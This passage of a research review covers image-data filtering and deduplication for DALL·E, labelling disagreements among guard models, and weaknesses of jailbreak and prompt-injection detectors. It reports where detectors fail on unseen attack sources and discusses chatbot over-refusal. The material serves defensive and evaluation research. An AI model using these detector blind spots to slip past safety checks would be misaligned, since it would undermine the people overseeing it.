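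OpenAI's filter reduced the share of women in the data, but a filter for attractive images had the opposite effect. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that developers use to select images with high aesthetic scores. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to pass a commonly used threshold, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. The scores used to train the model came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. A developer who applied both filters would have to count the remaining images to know the final share of women.

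### Weighting the images that remain

OpenAI corrected the shift by changing how much each remaining image counted in training. OpenAI gives the example of a data set that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining data are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Multiplying the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 2 for every dog image has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

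Real images do not come in two labelled kinds, so the team trained another classifier to estimate the weights. They drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered data sets and trained the classifier to predict which set an image came from. Let *u*(*x*) be the frequency of image *x* in the unfiltered data and *f*(*x*) its frequency in the filtered data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* came from the unfiltered set is *u*(*x*) / (*u*(*x*) + *f*(*x*)), and the probability that it came from the filtered set is *f*(*x*) / (*u*(*x*) + *f*(*x*)). Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

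$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{u(x)}{f(x)}$$

This is called a density ratio. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5. The weight for cats is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

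The weight also equals the share of all images that the filters kept, divided by the share of images like *x* that they kept. The filters kept about 95% of all images, so a weight of 4 means they kept only about 24% of images like *x*.

The classifier must be weak so that it estimates the share kept among images of a given kind, rather than whether each individual image passed. A classifier that had learned exactly what the filters do would put the share kept at 100% for every remaining image, so all would get the same weight of 0.95 and the correction would do nothing. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on a small CLIP model, which could detect broad categories affected by the filters but could not predict with certainty whether a particular image would pass.

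A weak classifier can't distinguish the changes the developers wanted from those they didn't. It presumably also gives extra weight to harmless images that resemble violent or sexual ones, because the filters removed many images like them. If the filters removed every image of some kind, no weighting can restore it.

After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where the team had seen bias. Most of the caption words the team checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. Of "woman" and "man", one ended up about 1% below its original frequency and the other about 1% above, but the post is inconsistent about which is which. It first gives the earlier reductions as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", then reverses them. The Decoder's news report on the post, *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, lists the words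 in the order that fits the first figures, without mentioning the discrepancy. Either way, the ratio between the two words ended up within about 2% of its original value.

The correction aims to match the unfiltered data, which already led to more images of male than female chief executives. Balancing the groups themselves is a different aim, and it can help safety classifiers as well as generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image prompts on 23,080 paired prompts across five English dialects. The filters treated dialects differently, by up to 28 percentage points, and the differences followed imbalances in their training data. Retraining with balanced groups reduced the bias, and a further test indicated that the gain came from the balance rather than from a training objective that focuses on the worst-performing group.

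### The clocks

OpenAI removed near-duplicates because predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. The team generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, sorted them by similarity to the training images paired with those prompts, and checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred copies, nearly all of them simple vector graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data. The post gives the example of a clock showing one o'clock, where the data also contained the same clock showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

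The team planned to group images that a neural network identified as similar and keep one from each group. Comparing every image with every other would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the team first divided the images into clusters and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a small subset of the data. It missed pairs whose images were in different clusters. Clustering a different random subset gives different cluster boundaries, so the team used five clusterings and searched for duplicates of each image in all five clusters it belonged to. This found 97% of the duplicate pairs in a test on a subset of the data.

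If each clustering had missed 15% of duplicate pairs independently, all five together would have missed fewer than one in 10,000. They missed about three in 100, so some pairs probably tend to fall in different clusters every time. Searching for duplicates within clusters is still current practice, and *IronViT* (2026) uses it to prepare data for a general image model.

These percentages measure how many of the similar pairs the faster search finds, not whether the images in a pair are interchangeable. The procedure deleted almost a quarter of the data set, and many of the pairs differed in meaningful ways. For example, two images of clocks showing times an hour apart look almost the same, but a model needs that difference to learn to tell the time.

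OpenAI tested whether removing duplicates made the model worse by training one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, with identical settings. Human evaluators slightly preferred images from the second model. That model also never reproduced a training image in a repeat of the 50,000-prompt test, even when the team compared its output with the entire training set. The result on copying is strong, but the preference test is weaker evidence about the clocks, since a general set of prompts could easily miss that the model had become worse at drawing particular times.

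The test also had no control that removed the same number of images at random. With identical settings, a model may train on each image more often when the data set is smaller, which could itself affect the result. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), a study of face-recognition training data, includes such a control to separate the effect of removing duplicates from the effect of having fewer images.

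How much a developer deletes depends on the data and on what counts as a near-duplicate. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open data set for image generators, used a model trained to recognise edited copies and kept images that were only similar in content. It removed 8.0% of its images, while OpenAI removed nearly a quarter.

*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the information lost when a program keeps only one captioned image from each group of similar ones. In 50 sampled groups, this rule deleted 187 records. Two AI models checked whether the surviving captions still contained every fact in the deleted captions that the image supported, and found a loss in 70 to 141 cases, depending on how strictly they counted. These losses were in the captions, whereas the clocks differed in the images, but in both cases a program judged records to be similar and deleted details that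 distinguished them.

Groups can also include dissimilar images. If a program joins the clock at one o'clock to the one at two, then two to three, and so on, the clocks at one and six end up in the same group. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier that made no false matches among the labelled test pairs, yet chains of matches put 7.7 million pairs of unrelated records into the same groups. Limiting the size of each group reduced that number to 385.

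### Who disappears with the duplicates

Deleting duplicates also makes some images more likely to be kept than others. If the program keeps one image at random from a group of ten near-duplicates, each has a 10% chance of being kept, while an image with no near-duplicates is always kept. Weighting each kept image by the size of its group would restore the original proportions, but also the repetition that led the model to copy training images.

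In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how duplicate removal affects demographic groups. They halved a data set of about 375 million captioned images using SemDeDup, which deletes images with similar content even if they are not copies. They then trained CLIP-style models on the full and halved data and tested how well each model assigned 52 labels, such as occupations, to pictures of people. The table gives the average difference between groups in the share of people labelled correctly, in percentage points.

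| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the average gaps for gender and skin tone and slightly narrowed those for age. On the label with the largest gender gap, that gap rose from 30.3 to 34.6 points. Scores on six standard benchmarks changed by less than one point, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen almost no harm. But the changes in the average gaps are also small, and Slyman and colleagues appear to have trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

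In a smaller experiment, Slyman and colleagues measured the effect on the data directly by deduplicating a set of images with demographic labels, repeating the clustering with ten random seeds. The share of people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, and the corresponding shares for skin tone and age fell by similar amounts.

FairDeDup, an alternative to SemDeDup, changes which image is kept from each group of duplicates. It uses text descriptions of 110 combinations of attributes such as age, gender and skin tone, and tracks how well the images kept so far in a cluster match each description. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description. This recovered between about a third and three-quarters of the lost share, depending on the attribute. Models trained on the resulting data had smaller gender and skin-tone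 gaps than those trained with SemDeDup, but a wider gap between middle-aged and younger people. FairDeDup also relies on a CLIP model to match images to descriptions, so it inherits that model's biases.

### What changed for DALL·E 3

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images when it prepared the training data for DALL·E 3. It added narrower filters for particularly important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Loosening the broad filters enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, because the sexual-content filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

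By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, female and young. The looser filters may have helped increase the share of women, but the system card does not report a separate test of their effect, and ChatGPT also rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the generator.

Looser filters leave more sexual material in the training data, so checks on the generated images matter more. OpenAI trained a classifier to block "racy" images, those with nudity or sexual content. It first labelled generated images by whether their prompts were safe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. Relabelling using a commercial image classifier lowered the false-positive rate on one test set from 16.9% to 9.6%, with almost no loss in the share of racy images caught.

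The classifier still missed images in which only a small area was offensive. The team therefore collected 100,000 harmless and 100,000 racy images. To avoid wrong labels, they kept only the harmless images that a trained classifier gave low scores and the racy ones that it gave high scores. They then pasted a racy image over a fifth of each remaining harmless one. If they had added only these images to the training data, the classifier could have learned to recognise a pasted rectangle, which would be useless on real output. So they made a matching negative for each positive by pasting a harmless image over the same area of the same picture, so that the two versions differed only inside the rectangle.

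Adding both sets raised the share of racy images caught in a difficult test from 48.4% to 64.1%, while the false-positive rate on the other test set stayed at about 10%. The difficult test contains only 64 images, so the improvement is ten more detections. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the pasted positives and negatives, so its results don't show how much the matching negatives contributed.

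## Guard models that disagree about what is safe

Papers from 2023 to 2025 describe five guard-model data sets that label text by different rules, so a positive in one can be a negative in another. Developers have to decide whether to label the prompt or the reply, because a chatbot can give a harmless reply to a harmful request. OpenAI faced a similar choice with images, and its classifier for racy images improved when the company labelled the images instead of the prompts behind them. Developers of guard models also have to decide which harms count and what to do when annotators disagree.

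### Five definitions of safe

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model from Meta. The company's red team, which normally looks for ways to make models misbehave, labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs using six harm categories. The guard model takes a list of categories as input along with the text it classifies. In some training examples, the developers deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". "Safe" therefore means that the text violates no category on the list, and text that is harmful in any other way is a negative by design. This lets a customer switch a category off by removing it from the list.

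For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023), more than 70 crowd workers judged questions and answers as pairs. A pair is safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include unethical behaviour and controversial politics. One example marked unsafe in the workers' guide is a reply that calls most supporters of Donald Trump poorly educated. Llama Guard has no category for politics, so the same reply would probably count as safe under its categories.

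*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a data set called WildGuardMix, most of it written by language models. GPT-4 checked the labels of the generated responses and their prompts. In an audit of 500 items, its labels matched the majority vote of human annotators for 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. The labels for prompts from real users came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which had categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sex and violence but none for fraud or drugs. Some of the 944 real prompts that the tool marked as harmless may therefore be harmful in other ways, though all 944 together make up only about 1% of the training data.

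In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had twelve annotators label 34,248 samples for Nvidia. The annotators could choose "Other" for harm that fit none of the listed categories and describe it in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud and malware.

The fifth data set has over 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and the rest by a vote among several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the vote matched a small human-labelled set with an F1 above 0.9. One of the data set's nine categories covers any "immoral or unethical content", so little harmful content falls outside the list.

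| Data set | Who or what labelled it | Harm outside the list | Refusing a harmful request | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta's red team | Safe | Usually safe, but not after a user mentions self-harm | No procedure described |
| BeaverTails | Crowd workers | Safe, but the list is broad | Safe, unless the reply leaves prejudice unchallenged | Several workers' labels for each pair in the larger release |
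| WildGuardMix | Mainly GPT-4 for training data, people for test data | Depends on the labeller | Has its own label, separate from harm | Majority vote on test data, with some items deleted |
| Aegis 2.0 | Twelve people, plus three language models for responses | Unsafe | Safe | Majority vote, with "Needs Caution" counted as safe |
| Qwen3Guard | People and Qwen models | Mostly covered by "unethical acts" | Has its own label, separate from harm | Third label, "controversial" |

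### When a refusal counts as safe

Most of these policies treat a refusal as harmless, with exceptions. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, Llama Guard's policy accepts only a reply that links to health resources, so a bare refusal counts as unsafe. In BeaverTails, a reply to a prejudiced question counts as unsafe if it does not rebut or discourage the prejudice.

WildGuardMix labels refusals separately from harm because a harm label can't show whether a chatbot refuses too much. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal would both be labeled harmless.

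Mislabelling refusals had a large effect in Aegis 2.0. Its annotators labelled whole conversations, and a conversation could be unsafe because of the user's request alone. Giving the response the same label would have marked many refusals as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the responses in unsafe conversations. When the classifier was trained without these votes, its F1 for harmful responses fell from 75 to 51 on WildGuard's test set, and from 79 to 52 on responses to prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that look dangerous. Scores for prompts changed by at most three points.

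### One prompt under five policies

*OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots refuse too much, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Under the benchmark, a chatbot should answer. The five written policies lead to different labels for this example.

Under Llama Guard's policy, the prompt is probably safe because it does not encourage theft. The answer is less clearly safe, because the "Criminal Planning" category includes statements that could help people carry out a theft, and a detailed list of methods could do that. If a customer removes this category, both count as safe.

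WildGuardMix would probably label the prompt harmless. Its developers deliberately generated negatives about sensitive but safe topics, and this prompt fits that description.

Under the Aegis 2.0 guidelines, annotators should consider the speaker's intent, which favours labelling the shopkeeper's question "safe". But the prompt's label comes from the annotators' vote on the whole conversation. If the chatbot had replied with instructions for stealing unnoticed, the annotators might have marked the conversation unsafe, which would have made the same question a positive example.

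BeaverTails labels each prompt and response as a pair, with no label for the prompt alone. The same prompt about theft would be part of a safe pair if the response told staff what to watch for, and part of an unsafe pair if the response was a tutorial for thieves.

Qwen3Guard's policy covers queries that raise potentially harmful topics, and it reserves the label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context. The shopkeeper's question plausibly fits that label. If so, it would be unsafe in the model's strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and safe in its loose mode.

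### Deleting, voting and adding a third label

An invented example shows how such differences affect test scores. Suppose a test set has 400 clearly harmful prompts, 500 clearly harmless ones and 100 borderline ones. A strict guard model flags all the clearly harmful and borderline prompts. If the test set's policy is permissive and treats borderline prompts as harmless, only 400 of the 500 flagged prompts count as harmful. The model's precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) is 80%, its recall (the share of harmful prompts that it flags) is 100%, and its false-positive rate is 100/600, or 17%. A permissive guard model tested on strict labels would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. Both models have an F1 of 89%, although each follows its own policy perfectly.

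If the developers delete the 100 borderline prompts, both models score 100% on everything, so an operator can't tell from the results that one of them will block the shopkeeper. Deleting borderline prompts from the training data also leaves the classifier with no information about where the developers want the boundary.

Majority voting keeps disputed prompts but hides the disagreement about them. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a borderline prompt harmful. A majority of three will then label about 65 of 100 such prompts harmful and 35 not harmful, although all were equally disputable. A second panel of three would reverse about 46 of those labels. A classifier can't predict these labels from the prompts because they depend on which annotators happened to see each one.

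Disagreement can also come from stable differences in values, in which case a vote produces the larger group's policy. All of Aegis 2.0's annotators live in the United States, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their crowd workers have similar cultural backgrounds.

Three annotators judged each item in WildGuard's test set and could answer "unsure". Rao and colleagues removed items on which no two annotators agreed, meaning those with one vote each for harmful, harmless and unsure. Items with a two-to-one split stayed in under the majority's label. Such splits were probably common, because agreement between annotators was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

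A third label keeps some of the information that a vote discards. Aegis 2.0's annotators could mark a case "Needs Caution" when they were unsure. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a gaming assistant could treat these cases as safe and a business product could treat them as unsafe. However, they counted these cases as safe in all their published experiments.

The Qwen Team had few human examples of controversial content, so it assigned that label automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one model was stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if their labels differed. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The report is inconsistent about which mix produced the stricter model. Extra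 safe examples normally make a classifier more permissive, as Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found with Wikipedia comments.

"Controversial" in this data set therefore means that a prediction changes with the class ratio, which happens to cases near the classifier's threshold. The label may miss other prompts that people dispute. If the original labels consistently mark some kind of prompt as harmless, both models will probably classify it as safe, even if another company's policy forbids it.

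### Scores that depend on the test set

Guard models rank differently depending on whose labels the test uses. The table gives F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* for harmful prompts. The Aegis test set is from the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, and ShieldGemma is a guard model from Google.

| Guard model | OpenAI's moderation test set | Aegis test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.5 | 71.5 |
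| ShieldGemma (9B) | 82.1 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 81.3 | 76.0 |

The models that do well on one set do worse on the other. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode produces the same pattern within a single model, which suggests that much of it comes from how each policy treats borderline prompts. The report's precision and recall plots show that WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but is too restrictive for OpenAI's set, where it flags many prompts labelled harmless.

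The Qwen Team found that labels were more consistent for responses than for prompts. The team suggests that some benchmarks allow a risky prompt on the assumption that the chatbot will respond safely, while others treat it as something to stop before it reaches the chatbot.

To test the third label, the team also trained a 4B version of Qwen3Guard with only two labels. On OpenAI's set, the two-label version scored 70.2 and the loose mode of the three-label version scored 80.2. On Aegis, the two-label version scored 86.1 and the strict mode scored 90.9. But these gains depend on choosing the right mode for each test set. Averaged over all seven English prompt sets, the two-label version scored 85.8, the strict mode 85.6 and the loose mode 85.1.

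The same choice affects the report's main comparison. The 8B model's average of 90.0 on these sets uses its better mode for each set. In either mode alone, it averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older competitor. An operator who knows their policy can still benefit from choosing a mode. But the published comparison does not include a two-label model with an adjusted threshold, which might provide some of the same benefit without a third label.

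Another option is to describe the policy in the guard model's prompt. Inan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's set, using a score that summarises precision over all levels of recall. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples of each. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard's improvement was modest, but it required no relabelling or retraining.

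### A false positive or a different opinion

*ORFuzz* (2025), which presents a competing method for testing whether chatbots refuse too much, disputes some of the labels in earlier benchmarks. For example, it classifies a prompt about fake investments as harmful, although *OR-Bench* lists it as harmless. If a guard model flags this prompt, the result is a false positive under the *OR-Bench* label but a correct detection under the *ORFuzz* label.

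Such a disagreement can come from what a benchmark measures. *OR-Bench* counts a refusal as a mistake if the chatbot could have given a safe and plausible answer. A chatbot can often respond to a question about fraud by explaining how to recognise it, so refusing can count as a mistake even if the user's purpose is bad. A prompt filter can't give that answer because it only decides whether the prompt reaches the chatbot.

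A few disputed labels can matter when a guard model makes few errors. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 prompts labeled harmless, a false-positive rate of 5%. If reviewers decide that 20 of the 50 are harmful, the rate falls to 30/980, or 3.1%. Retraining the model to pass all 50 would have taught it to allow 20 harmful prompts.

ORFuzz trained a model on human annotations to recognise needless refusals. Those annotations are better evidence than automatic generation alone, but the annotators also had to apply some policy. A developer who uses any such benchmark should read the prompts that the guard model flags before counting them as errors.

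### Requests with legitimate and harmful uses

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI argues that a binary boundary works poorly for dual-use requests, which seek information that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, often without wording that reveals which. OpenAI therefore trained chatbots to make the answer safe instead of judging the user's intent. It penalised unsafe answers according to their severity and rewarded helpful ones, including partial answers without actionable detail. OpenAI reports that this made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

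An experiment by the Qwen Team supports the idea that a safe answer need not be a refusal. The team trained a small chatbot using Qwen3Guard's judgements as the reward, then tested it mostly on harmful prompts. When safety was the only goal, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals, it refused only 5.3% of the time, yet WildGuard rated 98.1% of its responses safe.

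These results concern how a chatbot should answer, whereas a filter must still pass or block each prompt or response. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for making refusals more constructive, likewise keeps the boundary between what a chatbot answers and what it refuses. A filter can give a severity score or send controversial cases to a slower check, but that check must also pass or block them.

Models also disagree about policy when they judge the answer instead of the request. In the Qwen Team's experiment, WildGuard and a large general-purpose Qwen model both judged the responses of the chatbot that refused 5.3% of the time. The Qwen model rated 86.5% of them safe, almost 12 percentage points fewer than WildGuard did.

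## Malicious-prompt detectors trained on pooled data sets

The developers of those guard models had a person or a language model judge most items. Many teams that build detectors for malicious prompts instead label each prompt according to the collection it came from. They use published collections of attacks as positives and published collections of ordinary instructions as negatives. The attacks may be plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a chatbot's safety training) or prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other text that an AI system reads for its user).

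*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical mix of training data. Its defence begins with a small classifier, attached to the last layer of a chatbot, that sorts prompts into harmless, harmful and uncertain. The team trained the classifier on 3,000 harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, and 3,000 from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations. All 4,950 harmful prompts came from LLM-LAT. The two classes are close in size, which the team presents as a protection against false alarms.

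Having equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts does not remove the bias caused by their sources. A classifier could label all 10,950 prompts correctly by recognising the style of LLM-LAT. Harmless prompts in that style had almost no chance of entering the data, so LLM-LAT's usual phrasing and length look like evidence of harm, as the word "football" did in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. A feature that predicts the label by identifying the collection a prompt came from is a source shortcut.

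Fang and colleagues left the chatbot's own weights unchanged during training, and infer that their classifier reads safety boundaries the chatbot already had. The classifier's results on jailbreaks give little support to that inference. At their chosen threshold, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B confidently labelled 12 of 951 jailbreaks harmful and 2 harmless, and marked the other 937 uncertain. The complete system still blocked most of the jailbreaks, because it handles uncertain prompts with a slower method.

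Some studies do the same on a much smaller scale. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 probes to detect one kind of harm each, using 10 harmful questions and 10 general Alpaca instructions per probe. The probes were highly accurate on test prompts from the same two sources, but a probe that only recognised Alpaca instructions would also have scored well on those prompts.

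### Holding out a whole data set

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of this problem. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and has a commercial interest in how customers judge such detectors. However, the main finding counts against the paper's own probes.

Fomin pooled 18 data sets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related sets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text and six contain both. A classifier that ignored the text of each prompt and assigned the more common label in its source would be right about 90% of the time.

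Researchers usually test such a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Every source then appears in both the training and test data, so a shortcut based on a prompt's source works as well in the test as it did in training. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all the data sets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each data set.

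Fomin applied both tests to linear probes on four language models. The AUCs below pool the predictions for all data sets.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole data sets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper gives the gaps as 8.4, 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. On Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt ranks above an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. At the default threshold, the held-out probes caught 71% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 1% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

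Nearly two-thirds of those false alarms were harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails flagged 0.8% of the rest, while a probe trained on none of them flagged 17.4%. The second probe probably learned to treat email formatting as a sign of attack, because most of the other emails in the pool came from two collections of prompt injections, one entirely malicious and the other 95% malicious.

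Detection rates for attacks were just as uneven. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but only 43% of HarmBench, which contains similar requests. It caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, where the attack arrives in the output of a software tool, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the cross-validation scores alone, which were all above 0.99.

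The pooled AUC may overstate the loss a little. Each held-out set has its own separately trained probe, and the probes may score on somewhat different scales, which would lower an AUC that compares scores across them. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some data sets to 0.73 for another. But an operator who has to choose one threshold before seeing a new kind of traffic would have much the same problem.

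Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop with classifiers that use only word and character frequencies. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, they combined nine sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests. When they split the prompts at random, the best of these classifiers came within one point of a fine-tuned language model on F1. When they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, all of these classifiers scored below 0.43. Because 97% of that test set was malicious, flagging every prompt would have scored about 0.98, and an F1 of 0.43 means catching only about 27% of the attacks. The held-out sources also contain different kinds of attack, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of source alone.

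False alarms can also increase when a detector is tested on data sets other than the one it was trained on. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a standard classifier tested this way had a mean false-positive rate of 47%. The paper's method lowered this to 33%, but it missed 26% of attacks, compared with 17% for the standard classifier.

Vendors have also begun to use the test. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluated a commercial detector on 16 public benchmarks, holding out each in turn, and checked for near-duplicates and for a tendency to flag long prompts. The detector scored far below its average on one benchmark built on role-play. The paper's headline results still come from random splits, which put every benchmark in both the training and the test data.

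### Features that depend on one source

Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's source. It was right 96.6% of the time using the prompt's features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 sources. Information about the source is therefore easy to extract, and the malicious-prompt probes could have used it as a shortcut, although these results don't establish that they did.

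To look for such use, Fomin trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play, so a researcher can look up what a heavily weighted feature responds to. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the data sets, and let *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when data set *i* is left out. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio between them:

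$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and removing one data set lowers the weight to 0.3 while removing any other hardly changes it. The feature's retention is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15, so most of its apparent value came from that one data set. A negative retention means that the weight changes sign when the data set is removed, so that a feature that counted as evidence of an attack now counts as evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

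Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama would have passed a simpler check, because they are much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts across the whole pool. Only retraining revealed that their association with attacks depended on one source.

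A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, is the only source of such attacks in the merged pool. A feature that responds to requests for a secret password is real evidence of an attack, but it would lose most of its weight if Mosscap were left out. Six of the features classed as shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, and the retention score alone doesn't show whether they reflect the attack or the data set's formatting.

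Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The retention score is more useful for explaining individual alarms, where a reviewer can use it to spot features that may not mean the same thing on new data.

### Seven corrections that left the gap open

Fomin tried seven standard corrections, which changed the overall result on held-out data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Two gave more weight to prompts from small data sets, one balanced the kinds of attack and one balanced the classes, and all four left the result unchanged or slightly worse. Reweighting can't add harmless emails to a pool that has almost none, just as it couldn't restore a kind of image that OpenAI's filters had removed. Another correction trained the classifier on features from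 which an opposing network could not identify a prompt's source. It raised the overall result by 0.4 points, but its effects on individual data sets varied widely. Deleting the shortcut features raised the result by 0.7 points on Gemma.

The remaining correction removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the source. It made the probe 1.75 points worse, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Detection of attacks in one email data set rose by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent's attacks fell by 34. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify data sets partly overlap with those that identify attacks. This overlap is expected because six sources in the pool contain only attacks, so the features that distinguish them from the other sources include those that make their prompts attacks. Fixing this would require adding harmless prompts in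 the format of each attack source to the data.

### Data sets that contain both classes

The gap also appears in data sets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, so single-class sources cannot be its only cause. Fomin compared the two tests on five such sets, excluding one that is 95% malicious, and found that accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the set was held out. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points.

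Recognising the source helps little within these data sets, so the probe must have scored well on them in cross-validation in other ways. It may have learned regularities in how one team wrote or generated its attacks, and also the team's labelling rule. For example, the data set from the company Deepset counts political bias as an attack, and a detector trained on the other sources cannot learn this from them. As with guard models, some of these errors reflect differences in policy.

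The single-class sources may still have hurt the probe's accuracy on the held-out set, because the probe trained on all eleven of them in each of these tests. Training only on sources with both classes would separate the two explanations.

Leaving out a data set can also make a detector look worse than it would be in use. This removes the source's formatting, labelling rule and kind of attack from training together, whereas an operator who knew that users were trying to extract passwords would include some examples of that attack. Leaving out a data set can also make a detector look better than it would be in use, if the remaining sources share a method with the one left out. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had improved the probe's accuracy on the other.

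### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem by rewriting the test prompts. Their probe was a support vector machine, another simple kind of classifier, applied to the activations at the last token of each prompt. When trained on one harmful and one harmless data set and tested on other prompts from the same two, it was more than 98% accurate for every language model and pair of data sets.

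They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on unseen data sets. With Llama-3.1-8B and the better of the two harmful sets, the probe caught 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench, and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. With Gemma-3-27B and the other harmful set, it caught none of HarmBench. One probe on Qwen2.5-7B flagged 19% of Dolly and 11% of HarmBench, which is worse than random flagging at that threshold, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain all of these results.

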